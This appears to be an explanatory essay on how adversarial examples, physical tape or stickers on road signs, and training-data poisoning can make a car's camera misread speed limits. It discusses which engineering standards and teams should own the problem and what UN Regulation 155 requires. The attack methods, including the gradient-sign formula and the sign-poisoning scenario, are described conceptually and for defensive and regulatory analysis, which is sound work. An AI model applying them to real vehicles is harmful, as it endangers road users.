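# Safety and security of camera perception in automated and assisted driving

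## Safety, security and a camera that reads road signs

A perception system is the set of sensors and software that a vehicle uses to turn data from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a description of the road scene, such as where the lane runs, who else is on the road and what speed limit applies. Cars on sale today use such systems mostly to help a human driver. Wang, Xie and colleagues found in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) that at least thirteen of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States offer sign recognition through a camera behind the windscreen. A driverless car relies on similar software for all its perception of the road, and nobody on board checks the readings.

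A perception system can endanger people because a part breaks, because the software misjudges a scene that is too hard for it even though every part works, or because somebody interferes. Engineers treat these cases as functional safety, safety of the intended functionality and cybersecurity respectively, each with its own international standard. The categories overlap when a stranger alters a road sign and a car misreads it, although the car has no faulty part and nobody has broken into it. The technique behind this dates from 2013, when, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, two research groups independently discovered an effective way to compute small input changes that make neural networks err.

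### From lens to brake

Dede, Naydenov and colleagues describe a pipeline of perception, planning and control that usually turns a camera image, for example of a 30 km/h sign at the edge of a village, into the car's motion. Their account appears in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

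A camera delivers a stream of images, each a grid of pixels with colour values. Lidar measures distance more precisely but returns no colour, so the car relies on the camera to read signs. Dede and colleagues put a camera's range at up to 100 metres and list its weaknesses as dim light, bad weather and poor distance estimates. A car at 50 km/h covers 100 metres in about seven seconds, so a camera running at 30 frames a second gives the software about 200 images of the same sign.

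A detector draws boxes around whatever looks like a sign in each image, and a classifier gives each box a label from a fixed list. Some designs, such as the widely used YOLO, do both in one pass, while others first propose regions and then examine them, which is slower but tends to be more accurate. Signs are difficult for both designs because they fill little of the frame and the networks compress the image as they process it.

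Labels from single frames can flicker, so a tracker gives each object an identifier and follows it from frame to frame. Ordinary tracking typically holds a result for less than three seconds. Wang and colleagues observed in commercial cars that once the system has detected a sign, it retains the sign's type and position until the car has passed it, however long that takes. They call this spatial memorization. To hide a sign from such a system, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when a detection could enter the memory, whereas a single success is enough to make a false sign appear. Making the system read one sign as another presumably requires both keeping the true reading out of the memory and getting the false one in.

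The software then combines the camera's result with data from other sensors, a step called fusion, and may compare the speed limit it has read with the one stored in a digital map. The system's designers decide what happens when the two disagree. The planner takes the result into account along with other constraints, such as the route, the bend ahead and a cyclist at the kerb, and computes a trajectory with a desired speed. A controller compares that speed with the measured speed and corrects the difference using the actuators, in this case the accelerator and brakes.

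Real cars may not follow this scheme. Manufacturers disclose little, and Dede and colleagues warn that they based their account mainly on published research. They also describe a trend towards end-to-end designs, in which one network handles several stages or even turns camera images into steering commands. Such a car might never produce a separate "30" label that anyone could check.

### How pixels become a label, and how to change the label

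A classifier receives a picture of a sign as a list of numbers, 30,000 of them for a crop of 100 by 100 pixels with three colour values each. The usual design is a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over patches of the image. Early filters respond to edges or dark areas, and later layers combine those responses into more complex patterns. The last layer gives each possible class a score, and the highest-scoring class becomes the label. Developers train the network by showing it many labelled pictures while an algorithm adjusts its internal parameters until the outputs fit the labels, rather than by writing rules for what a 30 sign looks like.

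Software often rescales the scores so that they add up to one, which makes them look like probabilities, but they are poor evidence that the label is right. Dede and colleagues reproduce a photograph of a school bus that a well-known classifier labelled correctly with a score of 1.00. After a small, calculated change to the pixels, the classifier labelled it guacamole with a score of 0.98.

The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a learned model gets it wrong. Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x, let y be the correct label, and suppose that the classifier starts out right, so that f(x) = y. Let D be the set of changes that the attacker is able and allowed to make. Then x + d is an adversarial example if

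d ∈ D and f(x + d) ≠ y.

In much of the research, D contains only changes below a certain size. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) defines it as all changes whose length, by some chosen measure, is at most ε. Under the most common measure, no pixel value may change by more than ε. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do. It is targeted if the attacker wants a particular label t, so that f(x + d) = t, for example to have a 30 sign read as an 80.

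Finding d takes the same calculus as training. During training the algorithm works out how the error responds to each parameter and adjusts the parameters to shrink it. The attacker works out how the error responds to each pixel and adjusts the pixels to enlarge it. In the simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, every pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction makes things worse:

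d = ε · sign(∇g(x)),

where g measures the error and ∇g(x) lists its sensitivity to each pixel value. To a first approximation the error grows by ε times the sum of the absolute sensitivities. Suppose, for illustration, that the average sensitivity is 0.01 and ε is also 0.01. One pixel value then adds a ten-thousandth, which is nothing, but 30,000 of them add 3, and a shift of that order can easily put a different class on top. Stronger methods repeat the step many times and pull the result back into D after each one.

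Calculating d requires access to the model's internals, so researchers call this a white-box attack. An outsider attacking a commercial car would normally have to use a black-box attack, computing d on a substitute model and hoping that it also works on the real one.

For a road sign, D is quite different from a limit on pixel changes. Tape and printed stickers can produce large, visible changes, but only on the face of the sign and only in colours a printer can produce. The same d also has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. Attackers therefore optimise d over random transformations of the image, a technique called expectation over transformation, so that it keeps working as a car approaches.

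The definition assumes that y is still the correct label after the change. If someone repaints the 3 as an 8 so well that people also read 80, the correct label has arguably changed, and the result is a forged sign. The formula also doesn't require that anyone made the change on purpose, although the verbal definition does. Snow or peeling paint can supply a d that changes the predicted label.

Attackers can intervene at four points, and each calls for a different kind of access.

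- Digital changes alter the pixel values after the camera has captured them, which requires a way into the car's computer. In a demonstration of this kind Dede and colleagues added a faint pattern to a street scene containing two signs, and their detector reported more than a hundred.
- Physical objects alter the scene before the camera sees it. The attacker needs to reach only the sign, or a spot near it. NIST calls such attacks physically realizable and gives black and white stickers on road signs as an instance.
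- Interference with the sensor works on the act of capture itself, for example by blinding a camera with light or feeding a lidar false returns. Wang and colleagues keep these apart from attacks on the learned model, since the weakness lies at the sensor.
- Poisoned training data changes f and leaves the later image alone, or nearly so. Dede and colleagues imagine an attacker who puts up boards shaped like stop signs that read "SHOP". Cars stop and report an anomaly, staff label the pattern as one to ignore, and after the next software update a sticker over one letter is enough to neutralise a real stop sign.

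NIST classifies poisoning as a training-time attack and uses "evasion" for attacks that feed adversarial examples to a trained model. So, strictly speaking, the formula above covers only evasion.

### Functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers it for road vehicles in ISO 26262, which excludes hazards such as fire or electric shock unless a malfunction of safety-related electronics directly causes them. Functional safety analysis starts from a part that no longer works as designed, such as a camera chip that freezes and keeps delivering its last picture, in which the road is clear. A designer who has foreseen this failure adds a counter to every frame. When the counter stops, monitoring software turns off the function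 that relies on the camera and warns the driver.

The safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, concerns a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. It has a separate standard, ISO 21448, which fills a gap left by the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. That edition, since replaced, excluded "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken (ISO, 2011). A common SOTIF example is low sun, which shines straight into the lens and washes out the digits on the sign. The classifier then returns the wrong number or none, although no part is faulty. Engineers call the sun in this case a triggering condition, meaning a feature of the scene that sets off the hazardous behaviour. Possible remedies are better training data, a second source of information, or a rule that the function switches itself off in such light.

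Cybersecurity is the protection of a vehicle's functions and components against deliberate threats. According to Dede and colleagues, its engineering standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers managing cybersecurity risk for cars, including their components, software and interfaces, over the whole life cycle. UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity part of vehicle approval. The typical attacker is an intruder on the vehicle network. In one of Dede and colleagues' scenarios, the attacker enters over the internet through the head unit (the computer behind the dashboard screen), moves into the internal network, and alters the scene description as it passes from perception to planning, so that the car accelerates at a stop sign. They rate the potential for such an attack to spread as high, because an attacker could automate it across a fleet. They rate that potential as low for an altered road marking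 or sign, because it affects only the cars that pass it.

The borders between these fields are less clear than the examples suggest. Engineers may disagree about whether a camera lens covered in mud is a broken sensor or a hard scene. The UN rule for driver assistance discussed below counts sensor blockage as a failure.

### With and without a supervising driver

SAE International, an engineering society, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. Level 0 means no automation. A level 1 system either steers or controls the speed, and a level 2 system does both. These two levels are called driver assistance, and a human driver supervises throughout. From level 3 up, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task. Levels 3 and 4 work only within set conditions, such as on certain roads. At level 3, a person may still have to take over when the system requests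 it, while a level 4 system needs no human driver within its conditions. A level 5 system would work without such conditions.

The supervising driver can catch the system's mistakes. Under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approval rule for level 2 systems, the driver always remains responsible for controlling the vehicle. The regulation also defines controllability, a term used in every risk rating, as a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided once a hazardous condition has arisen. That probability depends partly on the driver when one is ready to brake, but in a driverless car it depends entirely on the vehicle itself and other road users.

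The regulation's original 2024 text divides control of the car's speed between the system and the driver. The system must try to determine the speed limit for its lane, display it continuously, and hold the car to a current maximum speed, which is either the driver's own setting or the limit the system has determined. When that limit changes, the system alerts the driver with a sound or a vibration, which the driver may switch off permanently. If the new limit is below the current maximum, the maximum drops automatically. If the limit rises, a driver's setting that is lower than both the old and the new limit stays in place; otherwise the manufacturer decides how the system responds, and must document that behaviour and demonstrate it to the approval authority. The manufacturer may include a step in which the driver confirms or rejects the change. Any resulting change of speed must remain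 controllable for the driver.

It is uncertain how much protection this gives. UNECE acknowledges that the better a system works, the more drivers are likely to trust it and the less they may supervise it. Driver monitoring can check for hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, but according to the regulation, it cannot directly detect whether the driver's mind has wandered.

### A 30 sign read as 80

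Where a street's speed limit falls from 50 to 30 km/h, a few strips of tape on the sign could cause a car to misread it. People would still read 30, but the car's classifier could return "80" with a high score, even from a sharp camera picture. Researchers have obtained a similar misreading from Tesla cars, which read a 35 mph sign as 85 when it had a piece of black tape on it.

Suppose first that the car has a level 2 system and a supervising driver. The display changes to 80, perhaps with a chime. Depending on the manufacturer's design, the car waits for confirmation or begins to speed up. An attentive driver sees houses and a crossing, and brakes. The regulation's cap on assisted speed doesn't help, because it is set at the country's highest speed limit, which is above 80 almost everywhere.

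In a driverless car, the planner receives 80 km/h as the legal maximum. A limit stored in the map, a bend or a slower car ahead may still hold the speed down. If nothing does, the car enters the street at 22 metres per second instead of 8, with about seven times the kinetic energy.

This case is hard to assign to any one of the three disciplines. Functional safety covers malfunctions, and a technician who removed and tested the camera and its computer would find none. SOTIF comes closer, because the system works as built but is not good enough for the conditions it met. Dede and colleagues even list stickers alongside direct sunlight and heavy precipitation among the things that degrade sign reading. But stickers differ from sunlight in that an attacker can compute where to put the tape to defeat a particular classifier, and can choose the street. A manufacturer can estimate from driving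 data how often the sun is low over a road, but not how often someone will carry out such an attack.

Cybersecurity does consider such a person, but it usually deals with intrusions. Here nobody has touched the vehicle, its network or its software, and the altered sign belongs to the road authority. Intent is also an unreliable basis for classification, since a teenager who happened to put the strips in the same places, without thinking about cars, would have given the camera the same picture.

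## Deciding whether a deceived camera is a safety or a security problem

A manufacturer has to assign the problem of the taped 30 sign to a team, such as safety or security. Each team would apply its own methods and look for the kinds of remedies it knows, so the choice affects what ends up in the car.

Everyday language is a poor guide to the difference between safety and security. Spanish, Russian, Swedish and Chinese each have one word for both. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes splitting the Chinese word, *anquan*, into two technical terms. *Safety Versus Security*, a nuclear industry conference paper by Clements and StJohn-Green, warns that a manager might refuse to fund security because "seguridad" already has a budget. English has two words, but engineers use them to draw two different distinctions at once.

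### Direction and cause

One distinction, which Clements and StJohn-Green credit to the software engineer Barry Boehm, is that safety means the system must not harm the world, while security means the world must not harm the system.

The other distinction is between accident and intent. Karanikas (2018) finds it in a much-cited paper by Burns, McDermid and Dobson, *On the Meaning of Safety and Security* (1992), which he reads as classifying events by whether somebody intended the bad outcome. The paper also defines a system as safety-critical if its failure could harm us directly, and security-critical if its failure could help others to harm us. By these definitions, a camera that reads speed limits for a driverless car is safety-critical, regardless of who caused the failure.

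Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) compared how people define safety and security in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Their paper, *The SEMA referential framework*, separates two distinctions, system versus environment and malicious versus accidental, whose initials form the name SEMA. In Karanikas's summary, security risks are malicious and come from the environment, while safety risks are accidental and arise from the system. These are only two of the four possible combinations. Five road events show where the usual labels work and where they don't.

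| Event | Direction of harm | Cause | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A camera chip freezes | Machine to people | Accident | Safety on both axes |
| Low sun washes out the digits | Machine to people | Accident | Safety on both axes |
| An intruder rewrites data on the vehicle network | People to machine, then machine to people | Intent | Security by cause; by direction, security first and then safety |
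| Wear turns a 30 into something like an 80 | Machine to people | Accident | Safety on both axes |
| A stranger tapes the 30 so that the camera reads 80 | Machine to people | Intent | Safety by direction, security by cause |

The network intrusion also ends with a car hurting somebody, but unlike the stranger with the tape, the intruder first has to change something inside the car, and a technician could in principle find that change.

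Deceiving a classifier could itself count as harming it. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) take roughly this view in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, where they treat the integrity of sensor data as an asset that an attacker compromises by placing a crafted object in the scene. On this view, the altered sign is a security problem in both the direction of harm and the intent. But low sun compromises the same data, so only intent would distinguish an attack from sun glare.

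Intent is a weak basis for deciding whether a deceived camera is a safety or a security problem, as the example of the teenager with the strips of tape showed. Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, in *Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, list altering a road sign to fool sensors and altering one "for fun" as separate attacks. In both, the attacker is a malicious outsider acting locally, and the only difference is whether the sign is the final target or a means of reaching the car. The paper also allows bad weather to count as a "passive attacker" when safety and security engineers analyse risks together, which may be convenient but removes the distinction between accident and intent.

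### What the standards include

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, deals only with malfunctions, but it defines malfunctioning behaviour to include unintended behaviour relative to the design intent. Reading a 30 sign as 80 arguably fits that definition. In practice, the standard's methods are for finding faults, and the classifier that misread the sign has none. The 2018 edition does require companies to keep functional safety and cybersecurity staff in communication.

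ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers hazards from functional insufficiencies. The insufficiency can lie in the specification, for instance if it doesn't mention that signs may carry stickers, or in performance, if the specification mentions stickers but the classifier still fails on them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) points out that the standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying on an assistance system to drive the car unsupervised. Someone who puts tape on a sign to deceive the camera isn't using the car, so the standard's coverage of misuse doesn't extend to that case. The scope statement also expressly excludes cybersecurity threats.

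The cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 defines a weakness as any defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, and a vulnerability as a weakness that somebody can exploit as part of an attack. A classifier that changes its answer about a road sign because of four strips of tape fits both definitions. The consequences also fall within the standard, which counts harm to road users. But the standard is difficult to apply here because it organises its work around the vehicle's own components and interfaces, which do not include the sign.

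A table in ISO 21448 assigns causes of hazards to standards. Attacks that exploit the vehicle's security vulnerabilities go to ISO/SAE 21434. Effects of the vehicle's surroundings, including weather, other road users and "passive" infrastructure, go to ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and other standards. A road sign is passive infrastructure, and putting tape on it can be an attack, so the altered sign fits both entries.

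A deceived camera remains partly a safety problem even though ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. The standard still covers a sign on which peeling paint happens to produce the same pattern as an attack, along with the insufficiency that makes the car misread it. The SOTIF team therefore has to deal with the weakness even if it may ignore the attacker. Pavlitska and colleagues reach a compatible result when they compare standards by the neural-network limitations each one covers. They credit ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434, but not ISO 26262, with covering lack of robustness, which includes vulnerability to adversarial examples.

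With the documents leaving room for argument, engineers and researchers have defended four answers.

### Security, because an adversary chooses the input

Safety engineers usually work with rates. For wear and weather, the quantity of interest, in the notation already used for adversarial examples, is

p = P(f(x + d) ≠ y),

where the change d varies as it does on real roads. An attacker needs only a single d in his set D for which f(x + d) ≠ y. The number p can be tiny while such a d exists and is easy to find.

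Suppose that one defaced sign in a million causes a dangerous misreading and that a manufacturer's fleet passes 100,000 defaced signs a day. The fleet then has one such misreading every ten days, at scattered places across the road network. An attacker who has computed a pattern that fools the camera can cause one whenever a car from the fleet enters a street he has chosen. If better training data cuts the rate of accidental misreadings to a tenth, they happen once every hundred days, but the attacker's pattern may work as well as before.

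An attack can also undermine redundancy. If each of two cameras misreads one sign in a thousand, and the errors are independent, both will misread one sign in a million. But if the cameras run the same network, they will probably both misread an altered sign. Clements and StJohn-Green give a nuclear example in which all the redundant pumps stop at a coordinated moment, which a safety analysis would treat as improbable. They add that such analyses typically exclude malicious action.

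Safety reviews tend to follow the product's schedule, whereas security reviews should follow outside events, such as the publication of a new attack. Much of the research literature assumes that a deceived camera is a security problem. Yan and Yin, for example, introduce maliciously modified traffic signs as a security risk of cyber-physical systems.

Most of a security team's tools control access. Encryption, authentication and network separation keep intruders out of the car's systems, but someone who puts tape on a speed sign doesn't need to get into them. A better classifier would help, as would a planner that flags an 80 limit on a residential street as implausible, and both are the responsibility of the perception and planning teams.

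Security research is also weaker on the consequences of attacks than on the attacks themselves. In *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, Curran, Cho and colleagues (2024) criticize studies of attacks on perception for measuring success in incompatible ways. Some studies measure only whether the model misclassifies something. Few show that the vehicle then does anything dangerous, and those cover a narrow range of situations. A wrong label matters if the car acts on it, and safety engineers routinely work out whether it will.

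So the argument from the adversary is right about how to test the classifier, but it does not show that the security team should be responsible for the repair.

### SOTIF, because the weakness is the same whoever triggers it

If peeling paint and a vandal's tape produce the same pixels, the car behaves the same way, because the classifier cannot detect intent. From this point of view, the pattern on the sign is a triggering condition, as low sun is, and the insufficiency is the classifier's excessive sensitivity to it. Patel and colleagues list lack of robustness, meaning inconsistent behaviour on similar inputs, among the limitations of machine learning that can lead to performance insufficiencies.

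SOTIF also provides a procedure for sorting driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Engineers then try to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios by changing the function and testing it in simulation and on the road. Once somebody discovers that certain strips of tape make the camera read a 30 sign as 80, that scenario becomes known and the team can work on it. Many of the remedies work whether or not the deception was deliberate. For instance, comparing the reading with the speed limit in the map catches the false 80 whether paint or tape produced it.

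This argument is strong on repair but much weaker on evidence, because SOTIF testing learns about unknown scenarios largely by sampling them. Suppose that a test fleet passes 300,000 independently chosen signs without one dangerous misreading. A standard statistical rule then puts the true rate of such misreadings below about 3/300,000, or one in 100,000, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound applies only to signs drawn in the same way as the test signs. It does not cover tape that an attacker has positioned using an optimisation program, because the program searches for unknown hazardous scenarios that a test vehicle is unlikely to meet by chance.

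Weather also doesn't adapt when a manufacturer retrains its classifier on snowy signs. An attacker with access to the new classifier, or to a good substitute, can examine it and compute a new pattern. Curran and colleagues call the contest between attacks on perception and defences a game of cat and mouse, and note that defences are hard to prove secure. A SOTIF team that closed the case after one successful fix would be overlooking the attacker's ability to adapt.

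The claim that the weakness is the same is therefore true for any given picture, but not for the range of pictures a car's camera can be expected to capture.

### Joint analysis

If safety engineers understand the repair and security engineers understand the adversary, combining the two disciplines is an obvious next step. Some safety engineers consider this natural because they define an accident as an event that leads to a loss, and a hazard as a system state that can lead to a loss in bad conditions. Neither definition mentions intent, so both cover deliberate causes.

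Pavlitska and colleagues outlined a possible joint analysis for camera perception in vehicles of level 3 and above. The safety and security teams start from a shared description of the system, which in the paper's example is a neural network that turns camera images into a list of objects or a labelled map of the scene. The safety analysts then ask how each known limitation of such networks could lead to a hazard, and the security analysts ask how somebody could exploit it. The teams work in parallel, using HARA to rate safety risks and TARA to rate security risks, and then compare their safety and security goals.

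Comparing the safety and security analyses revealed differences that one analysis alone would have missed. Lack of robustness was rated serious in both. Lack of plausibility, where a network confidently reports something like a pedestrian floating in mid-air, mattered less for safety than for security, because an attacker could use odd objects to mislead the car without triggering its usual safety responses. The main weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that the risk levels rest on the authors' own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. The paper therefore demonstrates a procedure but gives little reason to trust the particular ratings.

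A better argument for joint work is that safety and security measures can conflict. Karanikas cites the locked cockpit door, which security experts wanted but which can endanger the people behind it. In a car, a filter might discard every sign that looks tampered with. It would reject the taped 30 sign that the camera misreads as 80. It would also reject a genuine 30 sign with a football sticker on it, and the car would continue at 50. A security team working alone might count both rejections as successes.

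The wider field of AI has had a similar debate. Qi, Huang and colleagues, in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), note that attackers can get round the safety training of language models. They argue that the two disciplines grew up separately and use their basic terms inconsistently, and that anyone managing AI risk needs both perspectives. Khlaaf, in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), is more concerned with keeping concepts apart. She objects to equating a system's safety with its doing what people intend, and wants developers to return to the established methods of safety engineering, beginning by defining the conditions in which a system will operate. The two papers conflict less than their emphases suggest, because teams can exchange findings more easily if each knows what its own terms mean.

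Companies may find a fully merged process hard to run. In *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, Johnson and Kelly (2019) observe that no unified methodology has been widely adopted, which they blame on unrealistic assumptions. They note that the two fields have mismatched processes and use language differently, and that many proposals unify them by leaving out such obstacles. Menon and Vidalis describe one obstacle in the United Kingdom, where safety engineers must reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" while cybersecurity operates in a very different regulatory and risk-assessment environment. A safety team and a security team can therefore agree on the facts about the taped sign but disagree on whether they have reduced the risk enough.

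Clements and StJohn-Green favour designing safety and security together from the start, but they warn against letting safety absorb security because they fear the organisation would lose the habit of thinking like an adversary. Asplund and McDermid report that several groups of engineers have applied their Cyber Risk Assessment Framework, a joint method, to safety-critical marine and defence systems. This is evidence that the joint approach is possible, but not that it is common across the industry.

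Johnson and Kelly instead propose that each discipline build its own argument with its own experts, but that the two must exchange information at fixed points. This looks more realistic for a perception system. The exchange would be fairly simple, with one team reporting dangerous patterns and the other reporting their consequences for the vehicle.

### Low priority, because removing the sign is easier

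Much of the early research on adversarial examples limited attackers to tiny changes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues questioned whether any real attacker would accept that limit. Somebody who wants cars to run a stop sign can cover it or knock it over, which requires no calculated tape and no knowledge of neural networks. Monteuuis and colleagues group both kinds of attack together, since their class of attackers who falsify road objects includes people who destroy, remove or severely deface them.

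Lu, Sibai and colleagues had already raised a different doubt in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). They photographed altered stop signs from various distances and angles, and the networks recognised the signs in most of the pictures. They concluded that an attack that works only at certain distances would hardly affect a moving car.

The objection about distance, that movement defeats the attack, no longer holds as a general claim. Attackers now use expectation over transformation to overcome the effects of movement, and researchers have fooled detectors that use moving cameras. Commercial cars are still harder to fool than laboratory models, partly because of the spatial memorization that Wang and colleagues observed.

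Gilmer's objection has held up better. It shows that a manufacturer must first deal with missing and covered signs, because they are more common than signs altered to fool the classifier, and no better classifier could read them. It also suggests that measures against ordinary sign loss, such as a stored map, will provide a good deal of protection. It does not show that a false sign has the same effect as a missing one and only takes more work to produce.

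Removing a speed limit sign can take away a restriction, but misreading it can also make the car treat a higher speed as permitted. If someone removes the 30 sign in the village street, a car without a map presumably continues at the previous limit of 50, with about 2.8 times the kinetic energy it would have at 30. If the car instead reads the sign as 80 and nothing else restrains it, it speeds up to 80 and has about seven times the energy it would have at 30.

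A missing sign misleads human drivers too, so a resident or road worker will eventually report it. People can still read a 30 sign with tape on it and have no reason to complain, so it may stay up much longer.

A supervising driver changes the comparison between a missing sign and an altered one. With level 2 assistance, an attentive driver can read the 30 on a taped sign and correct the car's error, but may know no more than the car does if the sign is missing, so the missing sign may well be the worse problem. In a driverless car nobody reads the sign independently, and the altered sign is more dangerous. Giving altered signs low priority is therefore easier to defend for driver assistance than for an automated driving system.

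The argument that easier forms of sabotage exist also assumes a rational attacker looking for the simplest way to cause a crash. Some people will put things on signs to prove a point or to see what happens, and some will do so without thinking of cars. A manufacturer can reasonably rank the calculated attack below the missing sign on its list of risks, but it has less reason to leave the attack out.

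### Assigning ownership

These arguments favour dividing the work by question instead of giving the whole case to one discipline. The SOTIF team should be responsible for the hazard that the car follows a false speed limit, and for the repair in perception or planning, regardless of how the pattern got on the sign. The cybersecurity team should work out which patterns an attacker could compute and what access that would take, and watch for new attacks. It should then pass the worst patterns it finds to the SOTIF team, which may not close the hazard until the repair has withstood them. One named engineer should sign for the result, because a case shared by two teams can easily end up with nobody responsible for it.

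The rule extends to other cases. The SOTIF team leads if no part is faulty and the car would need the same repair even if nobody had meant any harm. The cybersecurity team helps to set the test if somebody could make the failure more frequent or more harmful by choosing the input.

A frozen chip goes to functional safety because the repair involves a faulty part. Low sun goes to SOTIF because nobody can choose the sun's position, but a bright lamp aimed at the lens would also involve the cybersecurity team. A network intrusion goes to cybersecurity because the main repair is to keep the intruder out. The worn sign starts with SOTIF alone, but if somebody copies the wear, it needs the same tests as the taped sign. Poisoned training data goes to cybersecurity first, even though the effect appears on the road, because the attacker came in through the developer's own process.

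Each simpler assignment has a characteristic way of going wrong.

- Given to functional safety alone, the case is likely to end early. The engineers test the camera and the computer, find no fault and close the file, and the car still reads 80.
- If cybersecurity takes it alone, the team may decide that the attack is too laborious to be worth a defence. That may even be correct, but the decision leaves the peeling sign without an owner, and accidents need no motive.
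- If SOTIF takes it alone, the team may collect an impressive record of ordinary signs and declare the remaining risk acceptable. The record would be accurate, and the first person with a computed pattern would make it irrelevant.
- A joint process costs meetings, delay and arguments over whose acceptance criterion applies. If the attack never comes, the company has spent some of that money for nothing, though the repair still helps with dirt and wear.
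- Low priority saves the most if the sceptics are right. If they are wrong, the bill depends on the car: with a supervising driver it may be a moment of confusion and a foot on the brake, while a driverless car may enter the village street at 80.

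## What the law requires before a vehicle is sold

In most large car markets outside the United States, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. The authority studies documents, tests sample vehicles and certifies that the type meets the regulations. Many of these regulations come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), which meets under UNECE. Countries that have joined a 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals under the UN regulations they apply, so an approval from the Netherlands can also be valid in Japan.

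The binding vehicle rules rarely mention that a camera could be deceived, for example into reading a 30 speed-limit sign altered with tape as 80. Most of them contain general duties broad enough to cover this risk, but they leave the manufacturer much room to decide how seriously to take it.

### UN Regulation No. 155 on cybersecurity

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) applies to vehicles with at least one electronic control unit, now including nearly every new car. It has been compulsory for all new cars in the EU since July 2024.

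Approval has two stages. The manufacturer must first have a cybersecurity management system, a set of organised processes for finding, rating and treating cyber risks. These processes must cover development, production and the years that vehicles of the type remain in use. The approval authority, or a technical service (a testing organisation working for it), examines them and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. The requirement was looser for types first approved before July 2024. If the manufacturer could not have developed the vehicle under such a system, it had to show instead that it had considered cybersecurity adequately.

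The manufacturer then identifies the critical elements of the vehicle type and carries out what UNECE calls an exhaustive risk assessment. It must consider how those elements interact with one another and with external systems, every threat listed in the regulation's Annex 5, and any other relevant risk. Before approval, the manufacturer must protect the vehicle with proportionate measures and test whether they work.

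Annex 5 groups its threats under about thirty headings, most of which concern intrusions, such as break-ins at the manufacturer's servers, forged radio messages, corrupted software updates and infected USB sticks. No item mentions cameras or road signs. The closest is item 32.1, on physical manipulation, which gives three examples: adding unauthorised electronics to a vehicle, replacing a sensor with an unauthorised one, and manipulating the information that a sensor collects. The annex illustrates the last of these with the use of a magnet to tamper with a Hall effect sensor connected to the gearbox.

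A Hall effect sensor measures magnetic fields, and in a gearbox it registers how fast a part is turning. In a known form of tampering with lorries, a magnet can make the tachograph record a moving vehicle as parked. The sensor still works and its software is unchanged, but the magnet has altered the field it measures. Tape on a road sign does much the same to a camera by changing the light that reaches it.

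A manufacturer could object that the example concerns a magnet on the vehicle, not a sign at the roadside, and that it belongs to an item about tampering with electronic hardware. The regulation also defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and the tape does not threaten those components. The table of countermeasures lists item 32.1 with measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which suit a gearbox but not a sign, because a car cannot control access to a sign.

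Three other items come near the altered sign, and each has a similar difficulty.

- Item 6.1 covers accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source, which describes a taped sign quite well. But it belongs to the section on communication channels, and its countermeasure is to verify the authenticity and integrity of messages. A car can check the digital signature on a radio message, whereas a sign has none.
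- Item 16.3 covers interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. A lamp aimed at the lens might qualify. The countermeasure, security controls on systems with remote access, would not help against the lamp or the tape.
- Item 20.3 concerns attempts to get round monitoring systems, for example by blocking their messages. Here the annex adds a useful idea, that correlating data from different sources could mitigate manipulation of sensors. Comparing the camera's reading with the limit in the map would be a case of this, although the annex suggests it for another threat.

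Item 32.1 is therefore a weak basis for requiring protection against altered signs, and the duty to consider any other relevant risk is a better one. The regulation defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person, and it includes effects on the vehicle's safe operation among the possible impacts of an attack. Since researchers have published attacks on sign recognition for years, a manufacturer that left them out of its risk assessment would find it hard to call the assessment exhaustive.

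However, including the attack may change little, because the manufacturer rates the risk itself. If it rates the risk as low, it can argue that a proportionate response is small or unnecessary. If it rates the risk as high and the countermeasure listed in the annex is irrelevant or insufficient, it must find another appropriate one.

The authority's own checks partly follow these ratings. It verifies through documents that the manufacturer has assessed risks and designed countermeasures, then tests a vehicle to see whether it has the documented measures. It tests only a sample, focusing on risks that the assessment rates as high, so it may never test the vehicle's response to an altered sign if that risk is rated low. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer failed to consider the threats in Annex 5 or supplied too little information, but no clause requires it to run a test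 with an altered sign, such as one with tape on it.

Still, an examiner is supposed to know enough to ask about it. The regulation requires staff with cybersecurity skills and specific knowledge of automotive risk assessment, and a footnote gives ISO 26262, an earlier version of the SOTIF standard and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples. Authorities must also upload their methods and criteria to a shared database before first using them to grant approvals. Other authorities may comment, and if they cannot settle a difference, a UN working party has to agree on a common interpretation. So if one authority insisted on tests with altered signs, it could start a discussion about whether every authority should.

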